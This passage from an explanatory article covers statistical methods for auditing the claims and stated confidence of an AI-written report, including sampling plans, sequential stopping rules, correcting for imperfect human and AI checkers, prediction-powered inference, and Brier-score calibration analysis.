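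The method made the 13.8% estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for a simple random sample of the same size, because the auditor used 40 checks on a small group of claims. GAO's auditors use monetary-unit sampling when they expect errors in 10% of items or fewer, switch to another method above 30%, and decide case by case in between. A report with errors in 15% of its claims would fall in this middle range, where the method remains valid but may be inefficient.

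The points are also a matter of judgement, unlike the amount on an invoice. Two auditors might give the same claim different points and get different weighted error rates, although both could still estimate the unweighted rate correctly. The points would therefore be worth publishing with the result.

### When the auditor can stop early

A sample size fixed in advance may prove larger than necessary if the answer becomes clear after 40 checks, or too small if the result is borderline. But checking more claims whenever the result is disappointing makes the audit's stated confidence wrong. In GAO's table for a tolerable error rate of 5% at 90% confidence, an auditor may accept after finding no errors in 45 items or one error in 78. Suppose an auditor accepts if the first 45 items are clean, but after finding one error checks 33 more and accepts if those are clean. If the true error rate is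 5%, the auditor accepts after the first 45 items 9.9% of the time and after the additional 33 another 4.3%, so the risk of wrongly accepting is 14% instead of 10%. GAO therefore tells its auditors not to evaluate an extended sample with the same table.

Election officials have developed audits that let them look at the evidence repeatedly as it comes in. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result. According to Verified Voting (2022), an American election security organisation, they can stop as soon as they find strong evidence for the reported outcome. If that outcome is wrong, the audit will very probably continue to a full hand count, which corrects it. Under the statistician Stark's definition, a risk limit of 5% means the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome, and it never changes a right one.

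One way to build such a procedure is to treat each check as a bet. Suppose the auditor wants to show that fewer than 10% of the plain assertions are false. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that 10% or more are false, multiplying the stake by 0.95/0.90 for each true claim and by 0.05/0.10 for each false one. If exactly 10% are false, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average:

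0.9 × (0.95/0.90) + 0.1 × (0.05/0.10) = 1

A stake that does not grow on average has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore look at the stake after every check and stop if it has reached 20, with no more than a 5% risk of being wrong. Reaching 20 would take 56 checks if every claim were true, and each false claim would add about 13. A larger bet would multiply the stake by 1/0.9 for each true claim and reach 20 after 29 true claims in a row, but the first false claim would reduce the stake to zero permanently.

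*RiLACS* (2021) applies this approach to elections, where every ballot counts equally. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) extend it to items of unequal value in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*. They estimate the share of a company's money that is misstated, to within a chosen margin. They place a separate bet against each possible value of that share and discard a value once the bet against it has grown large enough. The audit stops when the remaining values form a narrow enough interval.

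In the simplest version, the auditor draws transactions in proportion to their reported value and divides each result by that transaction's chance of selection, as in monetary-unit sampling. If an AI system has predicted which transactions are wrong, the auditor can use its scores to make fewer checks. If the scores turn out to be uninformative, the method adapts and stops using them. In an audit of claims, the report's own stated confidence could serve as the scores, and the final interval would be valid even if that confidence was badly wrong.

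If the evidence stays weak, election officials can count every ballot, but an auditor of a report often cannot check every claim, so the audit may end without a conclusion. Stopping rules work best for a single yes-or-no question. An auditor who wants to estimate accuracy at three confidence levels may do better with a fixed sample, since stopping early at one level makes the estimate for that level less precise.

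### Why a pass means less for a longer report

The clean-sample bound limits the error rate, but it doesn't give the probability that a report is reliable once it has passed a partial check. That probability also depends on how likely the report was to be reliable before the check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calls this probability the predictive value of a pass.

In their model, a report has n claims. With probability p it is reliable, which here means that it contains no false or unsupported claims. Otherwise it contains f of them. The auditor checks b claims at random, and the report passes if all of those are true. An unreliable report passes only if the auditor misses every false claim, which happens with probability

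q = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways of choosing b claims from n. A reliable report always passes, so by Bayes' rule

predictive value of a pass = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose an auditor checks five claims at random from a report of ten, two of which are false if the report is unreliable. Of the 252 ways to choose five claims, 56 avoid both false ones, so the chance q that an unreliable report passes is 22%. If the report had a 50% chance of being reliable before the audit, a pass raises that to 82%. With the same two errors among 80 claims, five checks miss both 88% of the time, and a pass raises the probability only to 53%.

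| Claims in the report | Chance that an unreliable report passes five checks | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for a value of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 40 |

With two false claims, the auditor has to check half the report to reach a value of 0.8, whatever the report's length. To reach 0.9, the auditor has to check 7 claims out of 10, or 53 out of 80. The target depends on the stakes. If accepting an unreliable report would do four times as much harm as accepting a reliable one would do good, a reader should accept a report only at 0.8 or above.

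The fall is much smaller if longer reports also have more errors. When Bańka and Chudziak made a fifth of the claims false at every length, the value fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. A partial check therefore works poorly on a long report that is almost entirely right. Adding true claims to a report leaves its errors in place but makes it more likely to pass, and makes a pass less informative.

Bańka and Chudziak also tested the model on sets of claims from FEVEROUS, a benchmark in which each claim is labeled by whether text and tables support it. For every combination of settings, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable sets and simulated 20 audits of each. The measured values were 0.820 for ten claims and 0.532 for 80, almost exactly as the formula predicts. This suggests the arithmetic is right, but a close match was almost certain because the simulated audits followed the model's assumptions.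 The checker never made a mistake, and the sets contained benchmark claims, not real reports. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that real reports may also have claims of unequal importance and errors that occur together.

The starting probability matters at least as much. If an auditor already gives an 80-claim report a 90% chance of being reliable, five passed checks raise that chance only to 91%. The auditor also has to guess how many false claims an unreliable report would contain.

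Even a calibrated report should fail the model's standard. About 50 of the 340 checkable claims in the invented report should be false, so a sample of any reasonable size will almost certainly include a false one. The model is more useful for a small group of claims that must all be true for a conclusion to hold. For 20 such claims, the table shows that reaching a value of 0.8 takes ten checks if an unreliable group would contain two false claims.

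### Random, importance-weighted and confidence-ranked selection

If the auditor's aim is to find and correct errors, it often makes sense to start with the claims stated with the least confidence. Suppose the invented report is calibrated and the auditor has time for 120 checks.

| Selection | Checks at 95% | Checks at 80% | Checks at 60% | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67 | 35 | 18 | 17 |
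| Least confident first | 0 | 70 | 50 | 34 |

Ranking by confidence finds twice as many errors as random selection, but it leaves all 190 plain assertions unchecked, and these are the claims readers are least likely to check themselves. If 30% of them were false instead of 5%, the auditor would not notice. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that concentrating on low-confidence outputs can underrepresent errors among the confident ones.

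A ranking also depends only on the order of the scores, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out. If the report had given its three levels as 99%, 98% and 97%, the auditor would have checked the same claims. Calibration therefore doesn't affect how well a ranking works, so a good ranking isn't evidence of calibration.

Checking the least confident claims first can even find fewer errors than checking claims at random. Suppose the report hedges its sound claims and states its invented ones flatly, so that 20% of the claims stated with 95% confidence are false, compared with 15% of those at 80% and 10% of those at 60%. On average, an auditor who checks the 50 least confident claims would find five errors, while 50 random checks would find eight or nine. The auditor cannot know in advance whether the report follows this pattern.

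An independent check may be a better guide to which claims need review than the author's stated confidence. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) examines facts that language models had extracted for a database. At every review budget tested, a separate verification step ranked the errors better than the extracting model's stated confidence did. But even a better ranking provides little information about the claims left unchecked.

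Importance weighting directs checks to the claims that would do the most damage if they were false. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for ranking claims by both their impact and their chance of being wrong, while also considering the effort needed to check them and whether anyone could act on the result. In the paper's test, this combined ranking and a ranking by risk alone were nearly tied on one measure of harm avoided when reviewers could check 20% of the answers. The combined ranking did better on another measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors reviewers could fix.

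To estimate how often claims are true, the auditor needs to select them at random with known probabilities, which can be equal or weighted by importance. Checking only the top-ranked claims gives the rest no chance of selection, and reweighting can't correct for that. An auditor who also wants to find errors can split the budget between a random sample and top-ranked claims, and base the estimate only on the random sample.

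### A sampling plan for the 400-claim report

The auditor of the invented report decides on 120 checks, which would take six working weeks at two hours each. Drawing them at random from all 340 checkable claims would give unbiased estimates, but the number drawn at each confidence level would vary by chance. In about 95% of draws, the sample would include between 12 and 24 of the claims stated at 60%, and 12 would be too few to learn much from. So the auditor samples at random within each confidence level separately, treating each level as a stratum.

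| Stated confidence | Checkable claims | Checks if proportional | Checks if equal | Checks planned | Expected true in the planned sample if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 67 | 40 | 60 | 57 |
| 80% | 100 | 35 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| 60% | 50 | 18 | 40 | 30 | 18 |
| All | 340 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 99 |

The plan gives half the checks to the plain assertions because readers rely on them most and because small differences in error rate matter more there. If 10% of them are false instead of 5%, readers encounter twice as many errors as the report led them to expect. The auditor also checks more claims stated at 60% confidence than a proportional split would provide, since 18 checks would leave a standard error of nearly 12 percentage points. Thirty checks reduce it to about nine, which is still large. The scoring step covers how many checks are needed to measure calibration precisely.

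Because the plan checks a larger share of the less confident claims, the auditor has to reweight the results before estimating how much of the report is true. If the sample turned out exactly as expected, 99 of the 120 sampled claims would be true, or 82.5%. Weighting each level by its number of checkable claims gives

(190 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.80 + 50 × 0.60) ÷ 340 ≈ 85.4%

which is the correct figure for a calibrated report. Choi and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased even when the stated confidence is badly calibrated, because the auditor uses the confidence only to sort the claims into groups. The random draw within each group does the rest. Without it, 99 true claims out of 120 would establish only that between 29% and 94% of the 340 are true, since the 220 unchecked claims could all be false or all be true.

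The best way to split checks among confidence levels depends on how evenly the report's claims are spread across those levels. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, in which the model's confidence was very unevenly distributed. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every level got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when checks were allocated in proportion to the number of answers at each level. Equal allocation did worse because it wasted checks on levels with very few answers. Claims in the invented report are spread more evenly, and equal, proportional and planned allocations would all give a standard error of about 2.3 or 2.4 points for the overall share. The auditor can therefore choose the allocation that best suits the comparison between levels.

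The auditor should check any claim that alone would overturn the main conclusion if it were wrong, whether or not the random sample includes it. Under AS 2315, auditors should likewise examine an item in full when they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk on it. The auditor keeps these claims separate from the random sample and adds their results to the total projected from it.

Before checking any claims, the auditor numbers those within each level, draws the sample with a random number generator and records the seed so that others can reproduce the draw. The report's author should not learn which claims are in the sample. If many of the sampled claims share a faulty source, 120 checks provide less information than they would if the claims had independent sources.

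## Checking a claim when the checker can be wrong

The auditor now needs a true-or-false verdict on each of the 120 sampled claims. The checker may be a specialist, an AI system or one assisted by the other, and all of them make mistakes. Those mistakes do the most harm among the 60 plain assertions, where three claims wrongly marked false would double the number of errors expected from a calibrated report.

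### Three questions about a cited claim

A checker may ask whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. Software can answer much of the first question. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), a program requests each cited web address. If no page loads, it looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy shows that the page existed and has since gone offline. If there is no copy, the page probably never existed. By this test, between 3% and 13% of the addresses that ten AI models and agents cited were probably invented.

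The checker has to read the source to answer the second question and look beyond it to answer the third. For example, the report might take its figure of 22 tram stops in Port Arden from the council's construction plan. The plan exists and gives 22 stops, so the claim passes the first two tests, but it fails the third because the council dropped three of the stops before the line opened.

Huang and colleagues found a claim in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence attached, that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The attached study supports the claim, and a checker who read only that study would have had no reason to question it. But the researchers' AI checker judged the claim false because later studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular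 disease. Those studies counted a wider range of conditions, including high blood pressure, so the claim may still be true if "serious events" means only heart attacks and similar events.

An audit of confidence depends on the third question, because a stated confidence of 95% is a statement about truth.

### How often specialists were right

In DeepFact, Huang and colleagues tested how well PhD-level specialists check claims in AI-written reports in their own fields. Each specialist received six reports, written by three deep research agents, and chose the three they felt most confident about checking. The researchers sampled 40 claims per report, favouring those that were important or that an AI checker had marked as doubtful.

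Among these they hid 143 claims they already knew to be true or false, of which 120 were false. To make each false claim, they edited a sentence from the report to add a kind of error they had seen AI models make. In one sentence they swapped the two papers credited with two findings. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of the factors behind language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. The method takes little work because the researchers only have to confirm that the edit introduced an error. For the true claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, then had a language model and a person confirm that the source supported each one.

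The specialists knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Even so, they were only 60.8% accurate when working alone. When the researchers later revealed the test claims, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers, so disagreement over the answers doesn't explain the low accuracy.

In three further rounds, the specialists reviewed verdicts and evidence from progressively stronger AI checkers and decided whether to change their own verdicts. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. These three rounds together took them about half as much time as the initial round.

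The published percentages for the first of these rounds correspond to the following counts:

| Specialist alone | AI checker | Claims | Specialist right after seeing the AI's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The AI misled specialists on four claims, which is 2.8% of the total but about one in six of those where the specialist was right and the AI was wrong. The last row is more worrying for an audit, because when both were wrong, no specialist found the mistake on a second look. The study had no group that rechecked without AI, but this row suggests that rereading alone did little and most of the improvement came from the AI's evidence.

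Rejecting every known-answer claim would have scored 84%, because most were false. The set had only 23 true claims, too few to estimate reliably how often specialists reject a true one.

### What AI checkers cost and how accurate they are

Huang and colleagues also tested AI checkers on all 621 claims from the specialists' 15 reports, including the planted errors. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, summarises them and then queries each one in detail. If there still isn't enough evidence, it can search once more.

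| Checker | Underlying model | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | Negligible |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | Negligible |
| SmolAgents | GPT-4.1 | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not given |

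A checker that passed every claim would have scored about 59%, more than SAFE or VeriScore. Those two compare claims with short search excerpts and tend to reject a claim when they find nothing. GPT-Researcher recognised 99% of the supported claims, but its other scores imply that it also passed more than 70% of the unsupported ones. *EAVer* (2026) calls the share of unsupported claims that a checker passes the False Support Rate, and treats passing them as the most consequential error a checker can make. For DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, the scores imply that it passed about 20% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 8% of supported ones.

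Checking all 340 checkable claims in the invented report would cost about $400, at $1.16 each. The accuracy figures may overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because the specialists had revised the reference answers after reading its evidence. The test covers only 15 reports in five fields, and nearly half of the unsupported claims are planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. It also counts a claim as unsupported when the evidence is inconclusive, although such a claim may be true. The checkers can consult only existing literature, so they cannot settle claims that need a new experiment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are no longer leading models, and current ones would probably score higher.

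### Correcting the error rate

An auditor who knows how often a checker errs can allow for it. In the 400-claim report, suppose that the checker flags nine of the 60 sampled plain assertions as false, or 15%. On known-answer claims, it caught 90% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the true ones. If a share e of the plain assertions is false, the checker should flag

0.90 × e + 0.05 × (1 − e)

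of them. Setting this equal to 0.15 and solving for e gives

e = (0.15 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 11.8%

or about seven false claims in 60. Of the nine flags, two or three are probably mistakes, and the checker has probably missed one false claim.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. They point out that the uncorrected figure can be too high or too low. With this checker, it is too high when fewer than a third of the claims are false and too low when more than a third are.

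The distortion is therefore uneven across confidence levels. If the invented report were perfectly calibrated, the checker would flag about 9% of the claims stated at 95% confidence, 22% of those at 80% and 39% of those at 60%. The flag rates at 80% and 60% are close to the true error rates of 20% and 40%, but the rate at 95% is nearly double the true 5%. An auditor who accepted the verdicts without correcting for the checker's errors would wrongly conclude that the author was overconfident in the claims stated at 95%.

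The checker's mistakes also make the nine flags weak evidence of overconfidence. If the 60 plain assertions were calibrated, a perfect checker would flag nine or more of them in about three audits out of 1,000, but this checker would do so in about one out of ten.

The corrected estimate is also less certain than the raw one. Its standard error would be 5.4 percentage points if the auditor knew the checker's two error rates exactly. If the auditor estimates those rates from 100 known-answer claims, the standard error is 6.1 points with 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and 7.4 points with 20 true and 80 false. Most plain assertions are true, so the auditor mainly needs to know how often the checker flags a true claim. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the known-answer claims gives about four true ones for each false one here, roughly the reverse of DeepFact's mix.

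The share of true claims can differ between the known-answer set and the report. But the formula assumes that the checker performs equally well on both, which is doubtful when the errors in the known-answer set were planted. If the checker catches 90% of planted errors but only 60% of the errors the report's author made, the correct estimate of the report's share of false claims, from the same nine flags, is 18.2% instead of 11.8%.

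*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction fails. One danger is a weak checker, because the formula divides by the share of false claims the checker catches minus the share of true claims it wrongly flags. If those shares are 30% and 20%, the formula divides by 0.1, so chance variation in the number of flags has ten times the effect on the estimate.

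An auditor can also go wrong by using a checker's error rates measured on a different author's claims. Fiedler had the AI model Gemma 4 31B judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The difference between the two shares was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison of two models, using the same error rates for both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An auditor should therefore measure a checker's error rates on claims by the author under audit.

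### Prediction-powered inference

Known-answer claims are unnecessary if a specialist can check some of the report's real claims. In prediction-powered inference, the AI checker judges every claim, and the specialist also judges a random sample of them. The auditor takes the error rate the AI found among the claims the specialist did not check and adjusts it by the average difference between the specialist's and the AI's verdicts on the claims they both checked.

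For example, suppose that a specialist carefully checks the 60 sampled plain assertions and finds seven false, where the AI flagged nine. The AI also checks the other 130 plain assertions and flags 13, or 10%. The estimate is

10% + (11.7% − 15%) = 6.7%

The specialist's sample alone gives an estimate of 11.7%. The new estimate is lower because the AI flagged a higher proportion of claims in the sample than among the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more than its share of false claims.

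*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the method is unbiased however poor the AI checker is. A biased checker shifts both of the AI's rates by the same amount on average, and the subtraction removes the shift. But an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the checker has the 90% and 5% rates from before, the estimate of 6.7% has a standard error of 4.3 points, slightly larger than the 4.1 points from the specialist's sample alone.

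A refined version, called PPI++, gives the AI's verdicts a weight:

11.7% + weight × (10% − 15%)

Setting the weight to 0 leaves out the AI, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best weight here is about 0.47, which produces an estimate of 9.3% with a standard error of 3.2 points. To get that precision without AI, the specialist would have to check about 100 claims instead of 60.

Chen and colleagues also show that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. But it requires the claims the specialist checks to be a random sample of the claims under audit. Lee and colleagues found that the method becomes biased when the two sets have different shares of true claims, so an auditor can't use it when the specialist's set is mostly planted errors.

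Human verdicts are still needed. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on machine translation, where they could compare each estimate with human scores for the full dataset. With one AI judge, 95% confidence intervals based on the AI's scores alone contained the right answer only about 30% of the time. The large number of scores made these intervals narrow, but they were centered on the wrong value. Intervals that combined the same judge's scores with human scores contained the right answer close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

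### When AI verdicts save effort

When the AI judges far more claims than people do, the share of human checks saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the human ones, so a correlation of 0.7 saves about half. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms this rule in simulations but finds it less reliable with fewer than 20 human-checked items. The auditor plans 30 checks at each of the lower confidence levels, which is not far above 20.

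The size of the report also limits the saving, because with 400 claims the AI soon runs out of claims to judge. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.59, but the saving is about 40% because there are only 130 additional plain assertions.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a stricter limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. For an audit, the limit is most restrictive where the author is most reliable. If 95% of the plain assertions are true, the checker would have to be right more than 95% of the time to reduce the human labels by more than half.

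At the error rates implied for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, the squared correlation in a calibrated report would be about 0.53 for claims stated at 60% confidence but only 0.24 for those stated at 95%. The AI would therefore save the least human work on the plain assertions, which take up half of the auditor's checks.

### When the checker shares the author's blind spots

An AI checker may have learned from much the same text as the author and may get the same facts wrong. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a related bias, in which AI judges are overconfident in answers from their own model family. In Fiedler's biology test, the Gemma judge did worse on answers from the other Gemma model. But Mistral Large, a judge from a different company, showed a similar gap, so a shared family can't be the whole explanation. Choosing a checker from another developer is sensible but may not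 be enough.

Testing a checker on claims with known answers can fail to reveal the misconceptions it shares with the author. Suppose 20% of the plain assertions are false, but the checker catches only 40% of them because of these shared misconceptions. It also wrongly flags 5% of the true assertions, so it flags 12% in all. The checker caught 90% of the errors the auditor planted, so the auditor uses that catch rate to adjust for the checker's mistakes and estimates that 8.2% of the assertions are false, less than half the true figure. The 90% rate was too high for this report because the auditor's planted errors did not test the shared misconceptions.

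Prediction-powered inference can handle shared blind spots if the specialist does not have them too. The specialist's verdicts then reveal the errors the AI missed, and the auditor still saves some effort, though less than expected. But this protection weakens if the specialist relies on the AI's evidence, as DeepFact's specialists did in the later rounds. In the first of those rounds, no specialist corrected a mistake that the AI had also made.

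An auditor's instructions can also make an AI judge too lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose instructions included mostly examples of accepted answers accepted answers at a rate 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one benchmark. Instructions with mostly rejected examples did not make the judge too strict. Using equal numbers of both removed the inflation, though the judge's verdicts on individual answers remained unreliable.

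AI evidence makes specialists more accurate overall, so withholding it would be wasteful. As a reasonable compromise, the specialist can record one verdict before seeing the AI's evidence and another afterwards. If the specialist and the AI agree from the start, a mistake they share would go unnoticed, so the auditor can send a random few of these claims to a second specialist who sees neither verdict.

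## Scoring stated confidence against the results

After checking the claims, the auditor can score the stated confidence the way organisers score a forecasting tournament, where many people give probabilities for the same questions before the outcomes are known. Suppose the 120 checks of the invented report gave the results below, and assume for now that every verdict is right.

| Stated confidence | Claims checked | True | Share true | Expected true if calibrated |
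|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 57 |
| 80% | 30 | 22 | 73% | 24 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 18 |

The auditor weights each confidence level by its number of checkable claims and estimates that 77.9% of the 340 are true, while their average stated confidence is 85.4%.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A claim stated at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 if it is true and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is false. An author who gives every claim 50% scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats as the score of an unskilled forecaster.

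Squaring the difference matters. If the auditor used the plain difference, an author who believed a claim was 80% likely would expect a penalty of 0.32 for stating 80% but only 0.20 for stating 100%, so exaggeration would pay. Under the Brier score, an author who believes the probability is q and states p expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The author's stated confidence doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only if p equals q. The author therefore does best by stating their real belief, which makes the score proper. In the example, stating 80% gives an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for stating 100%.

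The logarithmic score gives a claim with stated confidence p a penalty of −ln p if the claim is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. It is also proper. Band and colleagues used this score, with the sign reversed, as their training reward.

The two scores differ most on confident errors. The Brier penalty for a false claim is 0.90 at 95% confidence, 0.98 at 99% and 1 at 100%. The logarithmic penalty is 3.0, 4.6 and infinity, so one false claim recorded as certain makes the whole report's score infinite. This sensitivity is awkward when the auditor, not the author, chose the confidence level for plain assertions. If the auditor of the invented report had recorded them at 99% instead of 95%, the Brier score would have risen from 0.171 to 0.176, but the logarithmic score would have risen from 0.549 to 0.664. The Brier score is usually the safer choice for a report that states few numerical confidence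 levels.

### Murphy's decomposition

A low Brier score may mean that the author is well calibrated, or only that most of the claims were easy. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared difference between each stated confidence level and the share of claims at that level that are true, averaged over all claims. Resolution is the squared difference between that share and the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are true, averaged in the same way. Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate.

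*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a forecaster who gives nearly the same probability every time can be calibrated but useless. An author who assigned 77.9% confidence to every claim in the invented report would have no calibration error, but the figures would not help a reader decide which claims to doubt.

Stated probabilities can be much too high overall and still help identify which answers are more likely to be right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), an AI model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in geometry and then attempted them. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and far worse than the 0.093 for saying 10.3% every time. Yet when a solved and an unsolved problem are paired at random, the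 solved one has the higher estimate about 71% of the time. The estimates were therefore useful for choosing which problems to give the model, but not for predicting how many it would solve.

### The Brier score of the 400-claim report

| Stated confidence | Checkable claims | Share true | Squared gap from stated confidence | Squared difference from 77.9% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 85.0% | 0.0100 | 0.0051 | 0.138 |
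| 80% | 100 | 73.3% | 0.0044 | 0.0021 | 0.200 |
| 60% | 50 | 60.0% | 0 | 0.0320 | 0.240 |
| Weighted average | 340 | 77.9% | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.171 |

With base-rate uncertainty of 0.779 × 0.221 = 0.172, Murphy's formula gives

0.007 − 0.008 + 0.172 = 0.171

Assigning every claim a confidence of 77.9% would have scored 0.172. The three confidence levels were therefore almost no use to a reader who took them at face value and already knew how much of the report was true. Sorting the claims into levels improved the score by 0.008, but overconfidence cancelled 0.007 of that. On the logarithmic score, the report does worse than assigning every claim 77.9%, at 0.549 against 0.528, because that score penalizes the nine false plain assertions more heavily.

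A calibrated report with the same three levels would score about 0.109. A reader could improve this report's score to 0.164 by treating "95%" as 85% and "80%" as 73%. Improving it further would require the author to distinguish true claims from false ones better.

### Whether chance could explain the gap

The previous step found that, if the checks were perfect, a calibrated report would have only about a 0.003 probability of producing nine or more errors among 60 plain assertions. The auditor tested three levels, which gave three chances of a false alarm, but tripling the probability to allow for this still leaves it below 0.01. At the 80% level, a calibrated author would do this badly or worse in about a quarter of audits. The only strong evidence of overconfidence therefore comes from the plain assertions. The size of that overconfidence is still uncertain, because nine errors in 60 are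 compatible with error rates from about 7% to 27%.

If the nine are the AI checker's flags, the probability is about 0.10 and the evidence is much weaker. Correcting for the checker's errors raises the estimated share of true claims to 79.9% and lowers the Brier score to about 0.153, compared with 0.161 for a constant forecast. In that case, the auditor should describe overconfidence as likely but not established.

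The exact match at 60% is weaker evidence than it looks, since 18 true claims out of 30 are compatible with an underlying accuracy of about 41% to 77%. The table below shows roughly how many claims the auditor must check for an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence, with a 5% risk of a false alarm at each level.

| Stated confidence | Checkable claims | Checks needed if accuracy is ten points lower | Checks needed if accuracy is five points lower |
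|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 50 | 160 |
| 80% | 100 | 110 | 420 |
| 60% | 50 | 150 | 600 |

The sample of 60 plain assertions is large enough to detect a ten-point gap. At the lower confidence levels, the report contains too few claims to detect a gap of that size. An auditor who checked all 50 claims stated at 60% would know exactly how many are true, but would still be unsure whether the author's "60%" can be relied on in the next report. To find out, the auditor would have to combine several reports by the same author.

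### Binned calibration error

AI researchers more often report binned calibration error, also called expected calibration error. They group forecasts into bins by confidence, find the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims. The invented report has only three confidence levels, so each level serves as a bin. Its error is 7.5 percentage points, which equals the overall difference between average confidence (85.4%) and the share of true claims (77.9%) because no level is underconfident.

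The measure is biased upward in small samples because chance gaps above and below zero cannot cancel. With the 60, 30 and 30 checks in this plan, a perfectly calibrated report would show an average error of about four points. If the auditor had spread the same 120 checks evenly over ten levels from 50% to 95%, the average would be between nine and ten points. Using fewer bins reduces this bias, but overconfidence at one level can then offset underconfidence at a neighbouring level in the same bin.

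Published comparisons can be hard to interpret because chance alone can produce a calibration error. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested AI forecasters on 287 questions and sorted the forecasts into ten bins. GPT-6 Astra had a binned error of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 0.110, although the two were almost equally accurate. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly across the bins would have an error of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's error may therefore be due entirely to chance, but Claude Opus 5.5 is probably miscalibrated.

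The simplest remedy is to calculate what a calibrated author would score with the same number of checks and report that score beside the actual one. The auditor can also subtract the expected effect of chance. In the invented report, this lowers the squared calibration error from 0.007 to about 0.0025 and the resolution from 0.008 to about 0.005. Keeping the sign of each gap shows the direction of the error and lets chance variation cancel out, though real errors in opposite directions cancel out too. When confidence takes many values, the auditor can avoid bins by fitting a smooth curve to all the results, but this requires assuming something about the curve's shape.

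None of these measures is a proper score, so the auditor should publish the Brier score and its resolution as well.

### The Verification Tax

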